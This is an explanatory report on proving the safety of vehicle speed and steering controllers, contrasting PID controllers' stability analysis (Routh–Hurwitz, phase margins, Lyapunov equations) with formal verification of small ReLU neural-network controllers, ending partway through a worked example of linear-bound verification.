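# Verifying neural-network controllers and PID controllers in safety-critical vehicles

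## What the two controllers compute and what it means to verify them

A feedback controller is a device or program that measures what a machine is doing, compares the measurement with a target, and issues a command to reduce the difference. Cars, aircraft and mobile robots rely on such controllers for low-level tasks such as holding a speed, following a lane and staying upright. The standard design is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which computes its command using three fixed numbers. A small neural network can do the same job, and researchers have trained such networks to steer cars and balance robots. Where a failure could injure someone, the vehicle's maker has to show in advance that the controller will behave acceptably. A mathematical proof is the strongest way to show this, and its difficulty depends heavily on which of the two controllers the vehicle uses.

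### A car holding its speed

Cruise control is a simple example of a controller. According to Caltech's *Cruise control*, a companion page to a control textbook, the controller senses the car's speed, compares it with the desired speed, and accelerates or slows the car as required. The error, e, is the desired speed minus the measured speed. Control engineers call the thing being controlled the plant, which here is the car and its engine. The plant and controller form a closed loop because each command changes the speed, and the new speed changes the next command.

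The car in the examples that follow has a mass of 1,000 kg and a drag of 50 newtons for every metre per second of speed. Both figures come from a teaching exercise, the University of Alberta's *Example: Modeling a Cruise Control System*. In that exercise the engine delivers its force instantly, which no real engine does, so the car here has an engine that lags by 0.5 s. The figure is realistic. *Time-Dependent Hybrid-State A\* and Optimal Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives about 500 ms for the acceleration signal of a research car to take effect, and models the delay in the same way, as a first-order lag. Two equations then describe the plant:

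1000 · dv/dt = F − 50 · v

0.5 · dF/dt = u − F

Here v is the speed, F is the force the engine delivers and u is the force the controller commands. After a sudden change in u, F makes about 63% of the change in the first half second and the rest gradually. Holding 20 m/s takes 1,000 N.

A closed loop is stable if it stays near its target after a small disturbance, such as a gust or a bump, and returns to it. Feedback can cause instability, and FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the same textbook, lists this among its drawbacks. Because of the engine lag, a controller that reacts strongly keeps adding force while the engine is still responding to earlier commands. The car overshoots, and the correction then overshoots in the other direction.

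A speed controller can be stable and hold its set speed with zero error, yet still be unsafe. Suppose it keeps the car at exactly 20 m/s while a slower car 50 m ahead travels at 15 m/s. The two cars collide in ten seconds. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) therefore treats the set speed as a performance objective and the following distance as a hard constraint. The gap divided by the car's own speed must never fall below a chosen number of seconds. If that minimum is two seconds, the car in the example needs a 40 m gap and violates the constraint after two seconds. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (Molnar, Orosz and Ames, 2023) derives "safety charts" that show which controller gains are safe, for use alongside the stability charts designers already had.

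### The PID law

A PID controller adds three terms:

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

An engineer has to choose only three numbers, the gains Kp, Ki and Kd. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) describes the terms they multiply as depending on the present error, past errors and the anticipated future error, respectively.

If the controller uses only the proportional term, with Kp = 450 and a set speed of 20 m/s, the car settles at 18 m/s. The error of 2 m/s produces a command of 900 N, which equals the drag at that speed. A larger gain reduces the error but cannot eliminate it, because zero error would mean zero force.

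The integral term removes the remaining error. As long as any error remains, the accumulated sum keeps growing and the command grows with it, until the engine supplies the full 1,000 N with no error left. Åström and Murray prove that if the command and the error both settle to constant values, the error must be zero, since otherwise the integral would grow without limit. The proof does not depend on the car's mass or drag. Caltech's cruise-control simulations support this result. With only proportional and integral terms, the car reached its set speed in about five seconds even when its mass varied by a factor of three.

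The derivative term adds a short forecast of the error. Together, the proportional and derivative terms equal Kp times the error that would exist Kd/Kp seconds from now if the error kept changing at its present rate. With Kp = 450 and Kd = 225, the forecast is for 0.5 s ahead, which equals the engine's lag. The derivative term also amplifies noise in the speed signal, and many working controllers are built without it.

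Badly chosen gains can still make the loop unstable. With Kp = 450 and no derivative term, the limit for this car, which can be calculated by hand, is Ki = 1,025. Above that, the speed swings more and more widely around the target. The example needs the lag because there would be no such limit if the engine responded instantly.

### The three-layer network

The neural controller receives the same three quantities, the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, as a list x. It computes

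u = W2 · ReLU(W1 · x + b1) + b2

where ReLU is the function max(0, x), applied to each number separately. With 64 hidden neurons the calculation runs as follows. Each neuron multiplies the three inputs by three weights of its own and adds a constant, the bias. It passes the result on if it is positive and outputs zero if it is not. The output layer then takes a weighted sum of the 64 results and adds one last bias. That makes 192 weights and 64 biases in the hidden layer and 64 weights and one bias in the output layer, 321 parameters against the PID controller's three. A second hidden layer of 64 neurons adds 4,096 weights and 64 biases, for a total of 4,481.

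The extra numbers let the network respond more stiffly to large errors than to small ones, which a PID law with fixed gains cannot do. For example, a neuron with a weight of 1 on the speed error, zero on the other two inputs and a bias of −2 contributes nothing while the error is below 2 m/s. If the output layer multiplies the neuron's result by 300, the neuron adds 300 N for every metre per second of error above that threshold. Sixty-four such neurons, each with its own threshold across three inputs, divide the input space into many regions with a different linear formula in each.

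The network can also copy a PID controller exactly, using only two hidden neurons. One computes ReLU of the PID command and the other computes ReLU of its negative; subtracting the second from the first gives the command. The architecture therefore doesn't force a network to behave worse than PID. But its behavior is harder to prove, because the 321 parameters can also produce many other control laws and nobody sets them by hand. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, trained a network with one hidden layer to steer a simulated car along a path. An evolutionary search adjusted all the parameters at once to minimize a cost function built mainly from the path-following errors. No individual weight in the trained network has a meaning that an engineer could check, as one can check Kp.

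Programmers call a network of this kind sequential, which refers to the order of the layers, not to time. *The Sequential model* (Chollet, 2020), a guide to the Keras programming library, defines it as a plain stack in which each layer has one input and one output. Tuncali and colleagues count the input as layer 1, so a network with one hidden layer has three layers. This report uses "three-layer network" in that sense. Keras does not count the input as a layer, so Chollet's three-layer example has two hidden layers and an output layer. With 64 neurons in each hidden layer, a three-layer network has 321 parameters under the first convention and 4,481 under the second.

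A PID controller has memory, because its integral term depends on every error since the controller was switched on, whereas the network always produces the same command from the same three inputs. Tuncali and colleagues call the first kind of controller stateful and the second stateless. Because the network is stateless, other code must add up the error, work out the rate of change from successive readings, and feed both to the network. That code is part of the closed loop, so any proof has to include it. The running example therefore has three quantities that change together under either controller: the speed, the engine force and the accumulated error. Recurrent networks do have memory, because they carry information from one step to the next, but Tuncali and colleagues expect this to make verification more complex.

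### Testing and verification

Testing a controller means running it in chosen cases and recording what happens, while verifying it means proving that a property holds for every case in a stated set. After training their steering network, Tuncali and colleagues tested it on a set of random paths and observed "reasonable performance". They then proved that a car starting within 1 unit of the path, with a heading within π/16 radians (about 11 degrees) of the path's direction, never strays more than 5 units from the path or turns at right angles to it. The proof covers infinitely many starting states, which no series of trials could do.

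The proof was narrower than the tests in another respect, though. It assumed a straight path, a constant speed and a simple model of how the car turns, whereas the informal trials used varied paths. A proof gives certainty only for the cases it covers, so the choice of cases matters as much as the proof.

Testing also falls further short of proof for the network than for the PID law. Three well-chosen measurements of the PID formula are enough to work out its three gains, and so its command for every other input, but three measurements of the network don't determine its other commands. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that testing alone cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical uses require. It expresses the verification task as an inequality, F(x) > 0 for every x in a box of states, where F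 combines the network with whatever else the property involves. The paper's software returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that the software neither proved nor disproved the inequality, so the controller may still be safe.

### Claims about the controller and claims about the loop

A proof can cover the controller alone or the whole closed loop. Suppose someone proves that the network commands zero force whenever the car is at least 2 m/s over its set speed. This proof covers only the controller, so it does not guarantee that the car stays within 2 m/s of its set speed. If the car reaches 22 m/s with a set speed of 20 m/s while the engine is delivering 3,000 N, the command drops to zero at once. But the engine force takes time to die away, and the car gains about another 0.4 m/s before drag overcomes that force. *Case Study* (2019), which concerns a small racing car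 under neural control, makes the general point that a safe network does not by itself make a safe system.

A claim about the controller becomes useful once a second proof connects it to the vehicle. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, work this out for a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The network receives the current sensor reading of the car's sideways position, x₀, and the previous one, x₁, and outputs a change u in the car's sideways velocity. The claim about the network is that

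|u + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

whenever both readings lie within 3.25 of the centre of the road (in metres, according to *Vehicle* (2024), an earlier paper on the same car). The claim about the closed loop is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

The two claims are very different, and a separate proof has to connect them. A specialised solver checks the inequality for the trained network. A theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument, then establishes that any controller satisfying the inequality keeps the car on the road for an unlimited time. In effect, the inequality requires the network's output to stay within 1.25 of u = x₁ − 2x₀, the command of a classical controller with a proportional term and a derivative term, each with a gain of 1.

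The alternative is to treat the loop as a single object from the start. Li and colleagues write the next state as x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), where x(t) is the current state, f describes the plant and π is the neural-network controller. To prove stability, they look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and show that it decreases at every step from every other state in the box. The proof covers the plant and network together, but it applies to the real plant only to the extent that f describes it accurately.

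### Three views

Engineers who need a provably safe vehicle can keep the PID controller for low-level control, because its three gains are usually enough and the mathematics for analysing them is mature. They can use a neural controller and prove properties of the closed loop directly, as *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (Detailleur et al., 2025) does for the stability of a two-wheeled balancing robot. Or they can leave the network unproved and place a proved monitor between it and the actuators to replace any unsafe command. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives safety conditions for highway driving that can be used either in such a monitor or to verify the network itself.

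## The case for keeping PID controllers

Engineers who would keep PID for low-level control argue that they can prove a lot about it with little work. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) describes PID as by far the most widely used class of controller among those that assume little about the machine. It also gives a car's brake control as an example of a safety-critical system that commonly requires verification. For the cruise-control car, the main proofs each take a few lines of algebra and rely on a property that the PID law has and a ReLU network generally lacks.

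### Linearity and the transfer function

A PID controller is linear. Doubling the error at every moment doubles the command, and adding two error histories gives the sum of their commands. With Kp = 500, the proportional term gives 500 N for an error of 1 m/s and 2,000 N for an error of 4 m/s. A network that copies this term and includes the neuron from the earlier example, which adds 300 N for each m/s of error above 2 m/s, also gives 500 N at 1 m/s. At 4 m/s it gives 2,600 N, more than five times the force for four times the error.

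The car's two equations are also linear, so the whole closed loop is linear. Suppose the car has settled at its set speed with Kp = 500, Ki = 100 and Kd = 100, and then reaches a 5% slope, which pulls it back with about 500 N. Solving the equations shows that the car slows by at most 0.70 m/s, about three seconds after the slope begins, and then recovers. Because the loop is linear, a slope that pulls twice as hard slows the car by exactly twice as much, with the same timing, so there is no need to solve the equations again.

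The same response also limits the speed error on any other road, because every pattern of hills and gusts is a sum of small steps in force, and the car's response is the sum of its responses to those steps. If the disturbing force never exceeds 500 N in either direction, the worst pattern is essentially a long 500 N push from behind that suddenly reverses. This 1,000 N step causes a speed error of 1.4 m/s, and earlier reversals can add only about another 0.01 m/s. A car that starts out settled therefore stays within about 1.42 m/s of its set speed for any pattern of hills and gusts within that limit, and proving this required solving only one equation.

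Engineers usually work with a more compact description, the transfer function. If the input to a stable linear system is a steady wave, the output settles into a wave of the same frequency, changed only in size and timing. The transfer function gives both changes at every frequency. To find it, one replaces each differentiation in the equations with multiplication by a symbol s. The car's equations become (1000s + 50)v = F and (0.5s + 1)F = u, so the plant's transfer function is

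P(s) = v/u = 1 / ((1000s + 50)(0.5s + 1))

and the controller's is

C(s) = Kp + Ki/s + Kd·s

With the loop closed, the ratio of actual speed to set speed is PC/(1 + PC). Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is the frequency in radians per second, gives the response to a sine wave. Setting s = 0 gives the response to a constant set speed. That ratio is exactly 1, so the car settles at the set speed. A ReLU network has no transfer function in this sense, because its response to a sine wave changes with the size of the wave.

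### One inequality for a family of controllers

Multiplying out the denominator of PC/(1 + PC) gives a polynomial that contains everything about the loop's stability:

mτs³ + (m + bτ + Kd)s² + (b + Kp)s + Ki

Here m is the car's mass, b its drag coefficient and τ the engine lag. Each root of the polynomial corresponds to a natural motion of the loop, which dies away if the root's real part is negative. With the gains above, the roots are −1.66 and −0.30 ± 0.18j, so all three motions die away, and the slowest shrinks by 63% every 3.4 seconds.

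Edward Routh and Adolf Hurwitz showed in the nineteenth century how to test for this without finding the roots. For a polynomial with an s³ term, all the coefficients must be positive, and the product of the middle two must exceed the product of the outer two:

(m + bτ + Kd)(b + Kp) > mτKi

With Kp = 500 and Kd = 100, the left side is 1,125 × 550 = 618,750 and the right side is 500 × Ki, so the loop is stable for every Ki between 0 and 1,237.5. The test is necessary and sufficient for stability, so any Ki above 1,237.5 makes the loop unstable.

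The inequality also accounts for some uncertainty about the car. With Ki = 100 it holds for any mass, so a full load of passengers cannot make the loop unstable. The engine lag could grow from 0.5 s to about 8.3 s before the inequality failed. Because this proof covers a whole region of gains and vehicles, an engineer who retunes the controller only has to check that the new gains lie inside that region. A proof for a neural controller normally covers one set of trained weights, so it has to be redone whenever the network is retrained.

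### How much delay the loop tolerates

A loop can pass the Routh–Hurwitz test and still be close to instability. The Nyquist criterion, which Harry Nyquist published in 1932, shows how close. The controller turns a small wave in the speed error into a wave in the command, and the engine and car turn that into a wave in the speed, which the controller subtracts from the set speed. The product L = CP gives the wave's change in size and timing over one trip around the loop. When L = −1, the wave comes back at full size and half a cycle late. The delay cancels the sign change from the subtraction, so the wave keeps itself going.

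An engineer applies the criterion by plotting L(jω) as a curve in the complex plane for every frequency. If neither the controller nor the plant has a growing motion of its own, the closed loop is stable exactly when the curve does not encircle the point −1. Unlike the polynomial test, the criterion handles a pure time delay without approximation. This matters in a vehicle because sensors, software and data links all add delay.

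The phase margin measures how far the loop is from instability. It is the extra lag that would make the wave return half a cycle (180°) late at the frequency where it comes back at full size. For the car with Ki = 100, that frequency is 0.503 radians per second, or one cycle every 12.5 s. The wave returns 115° late, so the margin is 65°, or about 2.25 s at this frequency. The loop stays stable as long as any extra delay is shorter than that.

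Raising Ki uses up the margin quickly, as the figures for Kp = 500 and Kd = 100 show:

| Ki | Stable? | Phase margin | Extra delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | yes | 65° | 2.25 s |
| 500 | yes | 23° | 0.55 s |
| 1,000 | yes | 5° | 0.09 s |
| 1,500 | no | none | none |

Designers commonly ask for a phase margin of at least 30°, so they would reject Ki = 500 even though it is provably stable. With Ki = 1,000, an unmodelled delay of less than a tenth of a second would make the car's speed swing more and more widely.

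The companion measure, the gain margin, is the factor by which the loop gain could rise before the loop became unstable. For Ki = 100 the gain margin is infinite, which is unrealistic because no real car would tolerate unlimited gain. Adding a pure delay of 0.2 s to the model reduces the margin to about 24, which is still very large.

### A Lyapunov function from one matrix equation

Finding a Lyapunov function for a linear loop is a routine calculation, while for most systems it takes ingenuity or a computer search. Let e be the speed error in m/s, f the engine force minus the force needed to hold the set speed, in kilonewtons, and z the accumulated error minus its settled value, in metres. With x = (e, f, z), the closed loop has the form dx/dt = Ax, where A is a constant 3 × 3 matrix.

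Now try an energy of the form V = xᵀPx, a weighted sum of squares and products of the three quantities. Its rate of change works out to xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. An engineer can therefore decide in advance how fast V should fall, write that choice as a matrix Q, and solve

AᵀP + PA = −Q

for P. For the car this amounts to six ordinary linear equations in six unknowns. If V is to fall at the rate e² + f² + z², the answer for Ki = 100, rounded, is

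V = 13.81e² + 2.93f² + 3.97z² − 11.91ef + 12.17ez − 5.00fz

This is positive everywhere except at the target, where it is zero, and it falls along every motion of the loop.

The equation has a positive solution of this kind exactly when the loop is stable. The method therefore always proves or disproves stability, whereas the neural-network verifier of Li and colleagues can also return "unknown". With a ReLU network in the loop, A would change from one linear piece to the next, and a V that falls in one piece may rise in another.

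### Letting AI choose the gains

Engineers can keep PID controllers and still use AI in the design. Schöning and Pfisterer (2023) set out this position in *Safe and Trustful AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, before most of the current verification tools existed. They considered several kinds of machines, including cars, which they judged against ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. They objected that a neural controller's parameters "defy complete testing" and warned that even systematic trials over a chosen range of inputs could miss anomalies.

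As a compromise, they proposed using AI to calculate the gains from recorded data before the controller goes into service, then keeping them constant so that the usual safety evaluation before deployment still applies. They advised against letting a network change the gains during operation in safety-critical processes, because engineers could not simulate and test everything the combined system might do.

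The compromise works because the stability proof doesn't depend on where the gains came from. Suppose a learning program proposes Kp = 500, Ki = 1,500 and Kd = 100 for the car. The right side of the inequality is then 750,000, which exceeds the left side, 618,750, so the engineer rejects the proposal without running the car or knowing anything about the program. If the program proposes Ki = 100 instead, the gains satisfy the inequality, and the engineer can compute their phase margin from the same model.

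The objection about testing is weaker than it was. Schöning and Pfisterer reported no experiment on a controller, and they illustrated the growth in parameters with image classifiers. Those have millions of parameters or more, while the network in the running example has 321. More importantly, a proof like the one by Tuncali and colleagues does not need complete testing. Networks still take more effort to verify, because they need specialised software, while a PID loop on a linear plant needs a line of arithmetic.

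Recent work better supports the offline route. In *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026) trained a controller with three adjustable weights that correspond one-to-one to the PID gains. The training minimised the expected sum of penalties on the plant's next state and on the size of the command over a single time step. If the command enters the plant's equations linearly and the training data vary enough, this expected sum is a bowl-shaped function of the gains with a single lowest point, so training reaches the same gains from any start. The training needs no examples of good control. On six classical control problems, the learned gains matched the exact solution to within 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

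Their convergence result does not show whether the resulting loop is stable, because it covers only one step ahead. Engineers can check stability afterwards with the Routh–Hurwitz test, or build the test into the search for gains. *Data-Driven Adaptive PID Control Based on Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) restricts its optimiser to gains that keep the loop stable, and notes that for linear plants the Routh–Hurwitz criterion gives the limits on those gains as formulas.

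### Who defends PID now

The preference for PID remains common in 2025 and 2026, although its defenders cite simplicity more often than proofs. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) compared several versions of PID with several versions of model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly uses a model of the plant to plan its next commands. An MPC that accounted for the actuator's limits did best. PID with a correction for those limits also did well, and the paper emphasizes that it needed just three parameters and simple tuning. It recommends reserving machine learning for problems that are hard to model, such as decision-making, rather than using it where classical control already has an easy answer.

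*Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) makes the argument from assurance most directly. It argues that controllers learned without any physical model give up the interpretability and assurance that safety-critical systems demand, so it favours a hybrid approach. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) applies language-model agents to tuning, and describes earlier hybrids in which reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, finds better gains while PID remains the controller in service. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) likewise reports that many learning methods add to a PID controller instead of replacing it. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which aims to get learned controllers into safety-critical industrial use, falls back on PID or MPC whenever it cannot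 certify the learned one.

Not all of these hybrids preserve the proof. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a design in which a learning agent can adjust a PID loop's gains in real time but never commands the actuator. Schöning and Pfisterer's warning applies to this design. In addition, the Routh–Hurwitz test assumes constant gains, so it does not cover gains that change during operation.

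Most of this evidence comes from chemical plants and buildings, where people usually have more time to intervene in a badly controlled loop than they would in a car. The best-known figure for PID's popularity also comes from industrial plants. Åström and Murray quote a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of regulatory controllers used PID. This is evidence of long experience with the method, but not that a particular vehicle is safe.

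### When the plant is not linear

The main objection to PID is that real machines are not linear, and that PID copes badly with strongly nonlinear ones. Schöning and Pfisterer accept this, and list nonlinear processes among the known limits of PID controllers. The tests above are for linear plants. For a nonlinear plant, engineers apply them to a linear approximation that is accurate near a chosen operating point, as a tangent is accurate near the point where it touches a curve.

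The approximation is good for cruise control. Air resistance grows with the square of the speed, so the drag coefficient b in the example depends on the car's speed. But with Ki = 100 the Routh–Hurwitz inequality holds for every b ≥ 0, so the loop is stable against small disturbances at any set speed. Åström and Murray compared linear and nonlinear models of a car under proportional-integral control and found little difference between them, as long as the throttle did not reach its limits.

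Other machines are harder to analyze. A linear model of a balancing robot treats the toppling effect of gravity as proportional to the angle of lean, which introduces an error of about 0.5% at 10 degrees and 21% at 60 degrees. For a robot arm, *Data-Driven Adaptive PID Control Based on Physics-Informed Neural Networks* found that formulas for the stable gains are "typically intractable". An engineer can still check any given set of gains, but no longer has a single inequality that covers a whole family of controllers.

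Félix-Arredondo and colleagues provide a small example of what a linear test can miss. Their plant includes a push that grows with the square of the error. They compared the PID controller that minimised the one-step cost with a controller that used the same gains plus a term in the squared error, which no PID law can reproduce. Close to the target the squared terms vanish, so both loops have the same linear approximation and pass the same stability test. From randomly drawn starting states, however, the PID loop diverged in 0.52% of cases, while the other diverged in none of 100,000. (The advantage does not always carry over to harder tasks: when they added a small neural network to heavily tuned PID controllers, the long-run cost fell by only 1.9–3.5%.)

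A defender of PID can answer part of this objection with the Lyapunov function. Near the target, the plant's nonlinear terms shrink faster than the linear ones, so the V found from the matrix equation still decreases there. An engineer can check how far from the target V keeps decreasing, and so obtain a region of starting states from which the loop provably recovers. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues found a region for their plant that contained most of the random starting states. But the calculation takes more than a line of arithmetic, and the region can be much smaller than the full set of states from which the loop recovers.

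The inverted pendulum is the standard model of a balancing machine. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* goes too far in claiming that a PID controller is guaranteed to bring the pendulum upright from any starting angle if a control Lyapunov function exists. A control Lyapunov function shows that at every state some command would reduce an energy-like quantity, but a PID law with fixed gains may not issue that command. A proof based on a linear model establishes that a balancing robot can recover from small tilts, but the engineer still has to find out how large a tilt it can recover from.

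## The case for proving a neural controller safe directly

Supporters of direct verification argue that a trained network is an exactly known function. Once its weights are fixed, the 321-parameter speed controller is a formula that fits on a page. Engineers know the car far less precisely, since its mass changes with every passenger. Mathematicians routinely prove facts about formulas like the controller's without trying every input. A ReLU network is also convenient to analyse, because each of its linear pieces is as simple as the PID law.

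The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues built a network that reproduced a PID controller's commands, then compared the terms that each controller adds up. The totals agreed, but the network's terms were about ten times larger than the proportional, integral and derivative terms and mostly cancelled each other out, so an engineer who read them would learn little about the controller. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered "manual reasoning about large DNNs" (deep neural networks) impossible and used software instead, which needs only the numbers.

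The case also depends on performance, because the extra work of verifying a neural controller is worthwhile only if it controls the vehicle better than PID does. Supporters point to vehicles with strongly nonlinear behaviour, where PID can lose accuracy and the simplest proofs for PID cover only small disturbances.

### How much better networks perform

One of the few recent comparisons on a real vehicle used a 23.2-ton Caterpillar wheeled loader, which hinges in the middle to steer. Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, compared a neural speed controller with three PID controllers. The loader responds with delays, and it has no sensor to show which gear is engaged. The network is recurrent, with two layers of 128 units, or roughly 200,000 parameters. Roullier and colleagues trained it by reinforcement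 learning on a simulator built from recordings of the loader, then ran it on the real machine without further adjustment. All four controllers drove the same production cycle:

| Speed controller | RMS speed error (m/s) | Variation in engine demand |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.511 | 0.111 |
| PID tuned for smooth commands | 0.709 | 0.035 |
| PID tuned on the machine (Ziegler–Nichols) | 0.569 | 0.258 |
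| PID tuned in the simulator for accuracy | 0.592 | 0.710 |

The Ziegler–Nichols method is a standard way to tune PID controllers that dates from the 1940s, so the controller tuned with it was a reasonable baseline. The network's error was 10% lower than that controller's, and it varied the engine demand less than half as much, which matters because abrupt commands can damage the transmission. But the network was trained for both accuracy and smoothness, and none of the PID controllers was tuned for both. A PID controller tuned for both might have narrowed the gap.

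A second test on the loader shows a larger difference between the controllers but deserves less weight. The target speed swung between 2 m/s forward and 2 m/s in reverse every 12.6 s. The network lagged by 1.3 s and had an RMS error of 0.91 m/s, while a PID controller lagged by 3.8 s and had an error of 2.35 m/s. That PID controller was unsuited to the task, since a loader that never moved would have had an error of 1.41 m/s.

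Unequal tuning is a common problem. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work on quadrotor drones and found that researchers had often compared a trained network with a classical controller that was tuned by hand, tuned only for hovering, or given no information about the path ahead. They repeated the comparison in simulation with these differences removed. Their classical controller had two nested proportional-derivative loops, and an optimiser chose its eight gains using the same objective that trained the network.

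Over 1,000 flights along curved paths, the network's RMS position error was 0.119 m and the classical controller's was 0.158 m. The network recovered faster from large initial errors, but it kept a small permanent offset, while the classical controller's error fell to zero. This difference in speed was clearest when the drone, now fitted with a fixed arm, had to catch a thrown ball. Both controllers caught nearly every ball when they had about two seconds to reach it, but when they had about a second and a half, the network caught them all and the classical controller caught about half.

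The network was also more sensitive to errors in the simulator. Kunapuli and colleagues trained one version without modelling the motors' lag and limits, then tested it with both included. Its position error was 0.856 m, against 0.234 m for a classical controller tuned on the same simplified model. When both controllers had the realistic model from the start, the error was 0.164 m for the network and 0.183 m for the classical controller.

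Liu and Huang (2025), in *Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID*, investigated where a neural network's advantage over PID comes from. In their simulation, a drone raises and lowers one end of a beam to bring a ball to rest at a target. The PID controllers oscillated whatever the gains, so Liu and Huang capped the drone's vertical speed. With the tightest cap, 0.1 m/s, PID succeeded in all 1,000 trials and took 2.6 s to settle the ball. The network succeeded every time without a cap and took 1.7 s.

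The network had eight inputs, including the beam's angle and the ball's speed, while PID had three, all derived from the position error. When Liu and Huang trained networks on PID's three inputs alone, the success rate fell to 90% with the tightest cap and 2% without a cap. They concluded that the network's advantage came from the extra measurements, not from better tuning or nonlinearity. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a network can imitate a PID law closely, so one that does worse than PID may simply have trained badly. But the experiment suggests that a linear controller with all eight inputs would have been a fairer comparison. The loader's network also had extra inputs, the steering angle and its rate of change.

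*Benchmarking Empirical and Learning-Based Approaches for Feedforward Steering Control in Autonomous Racing* (2026) compared learned models with compact empirical formulas for steering a race car. The models that best predicted the steering a manoeuvre required did not necessarily give better path tracking or lap times.

All the networks in the loader and drone tests are much larger than the 321-parameter example, which makes them harder to verify, but smaller networks can be enough. Costa Vianna, Goubault and Putot (2021), in *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control for an Autonomous Vehicle*, looked for the smallest network that could steer a simulated car, partly to make verification easier. They trained it to imitate model predictive control, which usually needs far more computation than PID. A network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, or 641 parameters, stayed within 0.39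 cm of the original controller's path around a race track. It computed each command in about 6 microseconds, compared with 6.75 milliseconds for the original. They did not compare the network with PID.

Networks therefore have a modest advantage over well-tuned classical controllers, mainly in fast manoeuvres and on machines with important unmeasured behaviour. These results give little reason to expect an advantage for a car holding its speed on a motorway.

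### Intervals and formulas

A very small network is enough to show how verification works. It has one input and two hidden neurons, and computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x is a speed error between 0 and 2 m/s and y is a force in kilonewtons. The force rises with the error until it reaches 1 kN and then stays there, so its true range is [0, 1]. An engineer wants a proof that the force never exceeds 1.2 kN.

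The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. As x runs from 0 to 2, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2]. The second neuron's input, x − 1, lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1]. The smallest difference these ranges allow is 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2. The force certainly stays within [−1, 2], but that range is too wide to prove the limit of 1.2 kN.

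An output of 2 kN would require x = 2 at the first neuron and x ≤ 1 at the second. Interval arithmetic allows this impossible combination because it does not account for both neurons receiving the same x.

The exact output range can be found by splitting the input range at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on, and keeping the formula on each side. Between 0 and 1 the second neuron outputs zero, so y = x and the output range is [0, 1]. Between 1 and 2 both neurons are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The combined range is therefore [0, 1]. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because interval arithmetic doesn't cancel the two copies of x. Between 1 and 2, it subtracts [0, 1] from [1, 2] and gets [0, 2].

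### Case splitting with a solver

Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues introduced, automates this kind of reasoning. It looks for a counterexample, here an x between 0 and 2 for which y is at least 1.2. If it proves none exists, the limit holds for the whole range.

Reluplex gives every ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The rest of the network consists of linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can solve. Reluplex at first lets these pairs of variables break the ReLU rule, then repairs the pairs one at a time. For example, it might begin with x = 0, the first neuron's output at 1.2 and the second's at 0, so that y = 1.2. The first neuron's output should equal x, so Reluplex changes x to 1.2. The second neuron's output should then be 0.2, and correcting it lowers y to 1.

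When repairs like these keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. If the second neuron is off, then y = x, which is at most 1. If it is on, then y = 1. In both cases y stays below 1.2, so there is no counterexample.

The first neuron never needed a split, because x is never negative. Skipping such splits makes the method practical, since in the worst case the number of cases doubles with every neuron. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off. Reluplex proved several properties, including that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is sufficiently close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

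*DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex, which it used in its evaluation, as sound (its answers are correct) and complete (it can settle any question of this kind given enough time). The solver Marabou began as a re-implementation of Reluplex from scratch, and *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a later version with many additions. With either tool, a hard problem may take so long that the engineer stops the run without an answer.

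### Linear bounds

CROWN is faster than a solver but gives up exactness. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and keeps those lines as formulas in x, so it doesn't lose the connection between neurons as interval arithmetic does. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

u(z − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)

The lower line is αz, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1.

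In the example with x from 0 to 2, the first neuron is always on and needs no approximation. The second neuron's input runs from −1 to 1, so

α(x − 1) ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2

Subtracting this from x gives bounds on the force:

x/2 ≤ y ≤ x − α(x − 1)

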